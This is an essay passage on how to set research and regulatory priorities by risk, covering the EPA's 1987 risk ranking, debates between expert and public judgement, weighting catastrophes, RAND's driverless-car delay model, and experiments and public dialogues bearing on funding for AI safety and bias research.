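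The match between the EPA's priorities and public concern doesn't prove that voters set the priorities. A notorious waste dump could have both alarmed the public and prompted Congress to act. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) listed public pressure as only one obstacle to objective priorities, alongside detailed laws, bureaucratic habits and poor data.

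Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked EPA's Science Advisory Board to review the study. The board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), recommended that the agency direct its efforts to where they could reduce risk most, and take damage to nature as seriously as damage to human health. It also recommended that the budget reflect risk, but only as far as the agency had discretion, because laws passed by Congress largely determined its spending.

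The ranking changed the debate about priorities sooner than it changed the priorities themselves. In *Science* in 1990, Roberts quoted the EPA's deputy head as expecting "a rapid evolutionary change, not a revolutionary one". In *Management Issues Facing the Environmental Protection Agency* (1993), Congress's auditors at the GAO still thought the agency needed to set priorities by risk.

### What a ranking leaves out

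A problem can rank low because the agency is already controlling it, as Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a campaigning newsletter, pointed out in its summary of the 1987 study. If a well-maintained dam keeps the risk of flooding low, that is no reason to stop maintaining it. Likewise, Waymo's low injury rate is a poor argument for cutting its safety research.

A funder also can't judge from the size of a risk how much good more money would do. The Science Advisory Board partly dealt with this by recommending that the agency focus on where it could reduce risk the most, instead of on the largest risks. That is harder to estimate for research, because researchers often don't know whether a problem has a solution until they have worked on it.

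National totals don't show how unevenly a risk is distributed. The staff checked their low ranking of waste sites twice because they knew how worried the public was. They kept it because few people lived close enough to be directly affected, although some sites were very dangerous. Better measurements won't settle whether a severe risk to a few people should come before a mild risk to many, because that is a question about fairness.

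The rankings in *Unfinished Business* were, in part, informed guesses, because the staff relied on incomplete data and new methods. People who wanted a cost-benefit test for every environmental protection nevertheless used the report to press their case. EPA Journal (1991) still discussed whether the science was good enough to set priorities.

### Experts or the public?

Supporters of expert judgement point to money that could have saved more lives if spent elsewhere. Stephen Breyer, who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, thought that public alarm, Congress's reaction to it and uncertain science made one another worse. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1995), he proposed an independent agency with the authority to coordinate the government's work on health risks.

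Zubler's 1994 review of the first edition of *Breaking the Vicious Circle* recounts Breyer's example of a waste dump in New Hampshire, where the last stage of cleanup cost $9.3 million. That stage would have let children safely eat the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp where children were unlikely to eat any. Breyer also compared a rule on aircraft-cabin fires, which cost about $100,000 for each life saved, with a hazardous-waste rule that cost $4.2 billion. At $100,000 per life, $4.2 billion would save 42,000 lives, if the government could find enough measures that cheap.

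Joe Biden, then a senator, called Breyer's ideas "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had already argued in the book that Congress could supervise a single group that published its criteria more easily than many officials making separate decisions. This is a good argument if the group does publish its criteria and Congress can overrule it. Zubler objected that Breyer still underestimated people's ability to judge risks when they have the relevant information, as workers often do about their jobs.

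*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) gives a reason not to follow public fear. When people feel strong emotions, they tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 may be cautious, but if she would also pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, she is ignoring a hundredfold difference in probability.

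Sunstein made an exception for outcomes to which nobody can assign a probability, where people might do well to concentrate on the worst case. This matters for runaway AI because, although experts do give probabilities for a catastrophe, these are beliefs, and estimates differ widely between groups. But the exception is of limited use to a funder, because people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any powerful technology, and concentrating on the worst case doesn't help the funder choose between them.

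Paul Slovic, whose surveys had mapped hazards by how dreaded and how unknown they were, thought that the public's idea of risk was richer than a count of deaths and included legitimate concerns that experts left out. Someone may know that radon, a natural radioactive gas, kills more people than a waste dump does and still object more to the dump, because a company put it there without asking the neighbours and keeps the profit while they bear the danger.

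*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) argues more broadly against Sunstein that people form beliefs about risk that fit their views of how society should work, a tendency it calls cultural cognition. Leaving decisions to experts who compare costs and benefits, as Sunstein proposes, would therefore remove people's values from the law as well as their mistakes. The article concedes that this might be the best defence of his proposal, since it would spare the law from divisive arguments about values.

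Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition itself results from people's limited ability to reason about risk. Kahan and Slovic answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that cultural values influence experts too, and that a democracy can't dismiss public beliefs about risk as errors.

Each side is right about a different part of the decision. Voters can reasonably say that an imposed risk is worse than a chosen one, but they can't settle whether chemicals from a dump have reached a well by appealing to their values. Knowing the chemistry doesn't give experts a special right to decide how much the neighbours' consent matters.

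With AI, the experts disagree about the facts as well. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, opposing guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how quickly AI's abilities would grow and whether people could recover from failures.

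Deferring to experts on runaway AI isn't enough, because somebody must decide which experts to believe. Values mattered more when the podcast guests discussed AI companions, where they disagreed about what counts as genuine human connection. The guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the analysis relied on models to infer many values that the speakers left unstated. Still, it suggests that public judgement can contribute more to decisions about AI companions than to predictions about whether people will lose control of AI.

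### When catastrophes count for more

Two people can agree on every fact about two risks and still rank them differently. In an invented example, risk A causes 100 accidents a year that each kill one person. Risk B has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 50,000 people at once.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 |
| Score if a death in a catastrophe counts three times | 100 | 50 × 3 = 150 |

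Risk A comes first if every death counts equally, but risk B comes first if a death in a catastrophe counts more than twice as much as any other death. Giving catastrophes extra weight is defensible because they could also destroy the hospitals, government and families that help survivors recover, and human extinction would leave no survivors.

A person can give catastrophes extra weight and still take probability into account. If the chance of risk B fell to one in 10,000, its score would fall from 150 to 15, well below that of risk A. Anyone who still put B first would have to be either giving each death in a catastrophe a weight of more than 20 or ignoring the lower probability. Disagreement among experts matters so much for runaway AI because a tenfold difference in the estimated probability changes the score more than the choice between counting a death once or three times.

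A funder also needs to know what the money would achieve. Suppose one research programme could remove 10% of risk A, and another costing the same could remove 2% of risk B. The first would lower A's score by 10 and the second would lower B's weighted score by 3, so the first is the better investment even though B has the higher score. If the second could remove 10% of risk B, it would be the better investment. A poll can help set the weight, but it can't show how likely each risk is or how much the research would reduce it.

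### Does waiting for safer cars cost lives?

People say they want driverless cars to be several times as safe as human drivers. If carmakers or governments hold the cars back until they meet that standard, people may die in crashes that cars only somewhat safer than human drivers would have prevented. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of this delay from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's report "The Enemy of Good".

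The model depends on how quickly people replace their cars, how quickly driverless cars improve, whether they change how much people drive, and whether other cars also become safer. Kalra and Groves ran it under 500 combinations of assumptions. RAND's article compares two scenarios in detail:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
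| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, introducing driverless cars early saves 520,000 more lives. Early introduction also saves more lives in the long run under every combination of assumptions, and in the short run under most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that it could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for cars that are 75% to 90% safer than human drivers.

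Much of the advantage of early introduction comes from assuming that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the early scenario, they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before cars in the late scenario go on sale. Companies can also improve their software with simulations and small test fleets. If large fleets add less than assumed, early introduction would save fewer lives. The conclusion depends less on this assumption for a car that is already much safer than a human driver, because it would save lives even if it never improved.

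The model also can't show how many deaths public fear has caused. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and the technology's shortcomings are enough to explain why. To attribute a death to fear, researchers would have to identify a car that was ready and would have gone on sale if the public had been less afraid. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, the driverless delivery company, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had not influenced the work.

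Kalra herself raised the main objection. A serious crash involving a relatively safe driverless car could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry, and this could cost more lives than waiting. RAND's two totals show how likely such a backlash would have to be. Suppose that it has a probability q and would prevent all 1.1 million of the savings from early introduction, and that late introduction carries no such risk. Early introduction is then better on average if

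1.1 million × (1 − q) > 580,000

which means that q must be less than about 47%. That is a demanding test for the objection, because a backlash would probably delay the cars instead of ending their use for fifty years. The industry survived the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, although Cruise's taxi service didn't. But few people had access to driverless cars then, and a crash caused by a car that millions of families owned might provoke a stronger reaction.

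Counting lives also leaves out who dies. Cars that are 10% safer than the average driver would still kill many people, including some who would have survived with a human driver. They might be pedestrians who never agreed to help improve the cars. Kalra thought the right standard probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The model can estimate how many people would die under each standard, but the public has a legitimate say in how the risk is shared.

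### Do stories of extinction displace concern about present harms?

Some critics of AI safety research fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar* argues against dismissing the possibility of catastrophe in this way. The two concerns need not compete for attention if people can worry about both.

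Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives can distract people from those harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They assigned participants to read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

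Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes would be. Stories about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

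The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such effect. Together the experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't immediately make people care much less about present harms. They didn't test the effect of years of coverage, and the participants came from a paid survey site.

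The experiments provide even less evidence about research budgets. A reader can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a funder can't spend the same dollar on both. Officials, donors and company managers set budgets, and they may not react as survey participants do. Research on extinction could therefore take funding from research on bias without any change in public concern. The public could also lose interest in bias while a university continued to fund research on it.

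Shares of published research can also mislead. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, 50 of them on bias. If a new donor pays for 100 papers on loss of control and other funders pay for ten more on bias, the share on bias falls from 50% to about 29%, even though research on bias has grown. The falling share does not by itself show displacement, which would mean that work on bias lost money or researchers it would otherwise have had.

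Researchers could look for signs that AI safety work displaced other research in the records of funders with fixed budgets, or follow scientists who changed subject and ask what they would otherwise have studied. Some of the money for the early AI safety grants seems to have been new, because Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy gave it out of concern about advanced AI. But the grants also paid for the time of established computer scientists, who could have worked on something else.

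### Asking the public

Polls are a weak guide to priorities partly because campaigners can influence which fears people report. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a campaigning organisation, tested messages about AI and concluded that nearby harms such as lost jobs raise concern more than extinction does. If funders followed the polls, a successful advertising campaign could redirect research even if nobody had learned anything new about the risks. A public dialogue or citizens' assembly gives people time to hear evidence and question experts before they give an opinion.

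Britain's public dialogue on driverless vehicles mainly asked on what terms people would accept the technology. The answers were more useful for writing rules than for choosing research projects, and it is hard to trace any change in research spending to the dialogue. The same is true of a Belgian panel in 2024, in which 60 randomly selected people spent three weekends preparing advice on AI for European leaders. Its recommendations were so broad that politicians could agree with them without changing a budget.

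Narrower questions produce more useful answers. In 2019 two citizens' juries in England considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. Most jurors preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. Britain's data-protection regulator, which had helped organise the juries, later stressed in its guidance that the need for an explanation depends on the context. Researchers working on explainable AI could use such results to decide which applications to concentrate on.

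An AI company has also changed a product in response to public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The company trained an experimental model on the results and found it less biased than a comparable model trained on the company's own rules. It later added a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities to the rules for its public models. The change was small, and the company decided which suggestions to adopt.

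The clearest example of public opinion changing a research agenda comes from nanotechnology. In 2008 a British research council held a public dialogue before inviting funding proposals for medical uses of nanotechnology. Participants favoured prevention and early diagnosis, which would help people look after their own health. They were less keen on devices that would diagnose and treat disease without involving the patient. The council changed its call for proposals to reflect these preferences.

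The council asked people to compare specific choices before it decided how to spend its money. Britain's fund for alignment research could do the same by asking a random group of citizens how much weight to give a small chance of catastrophe compared with frequent minor harms, then using the answer to divide its budget. Scientific reviewers would still decide which proposals were likely to work.
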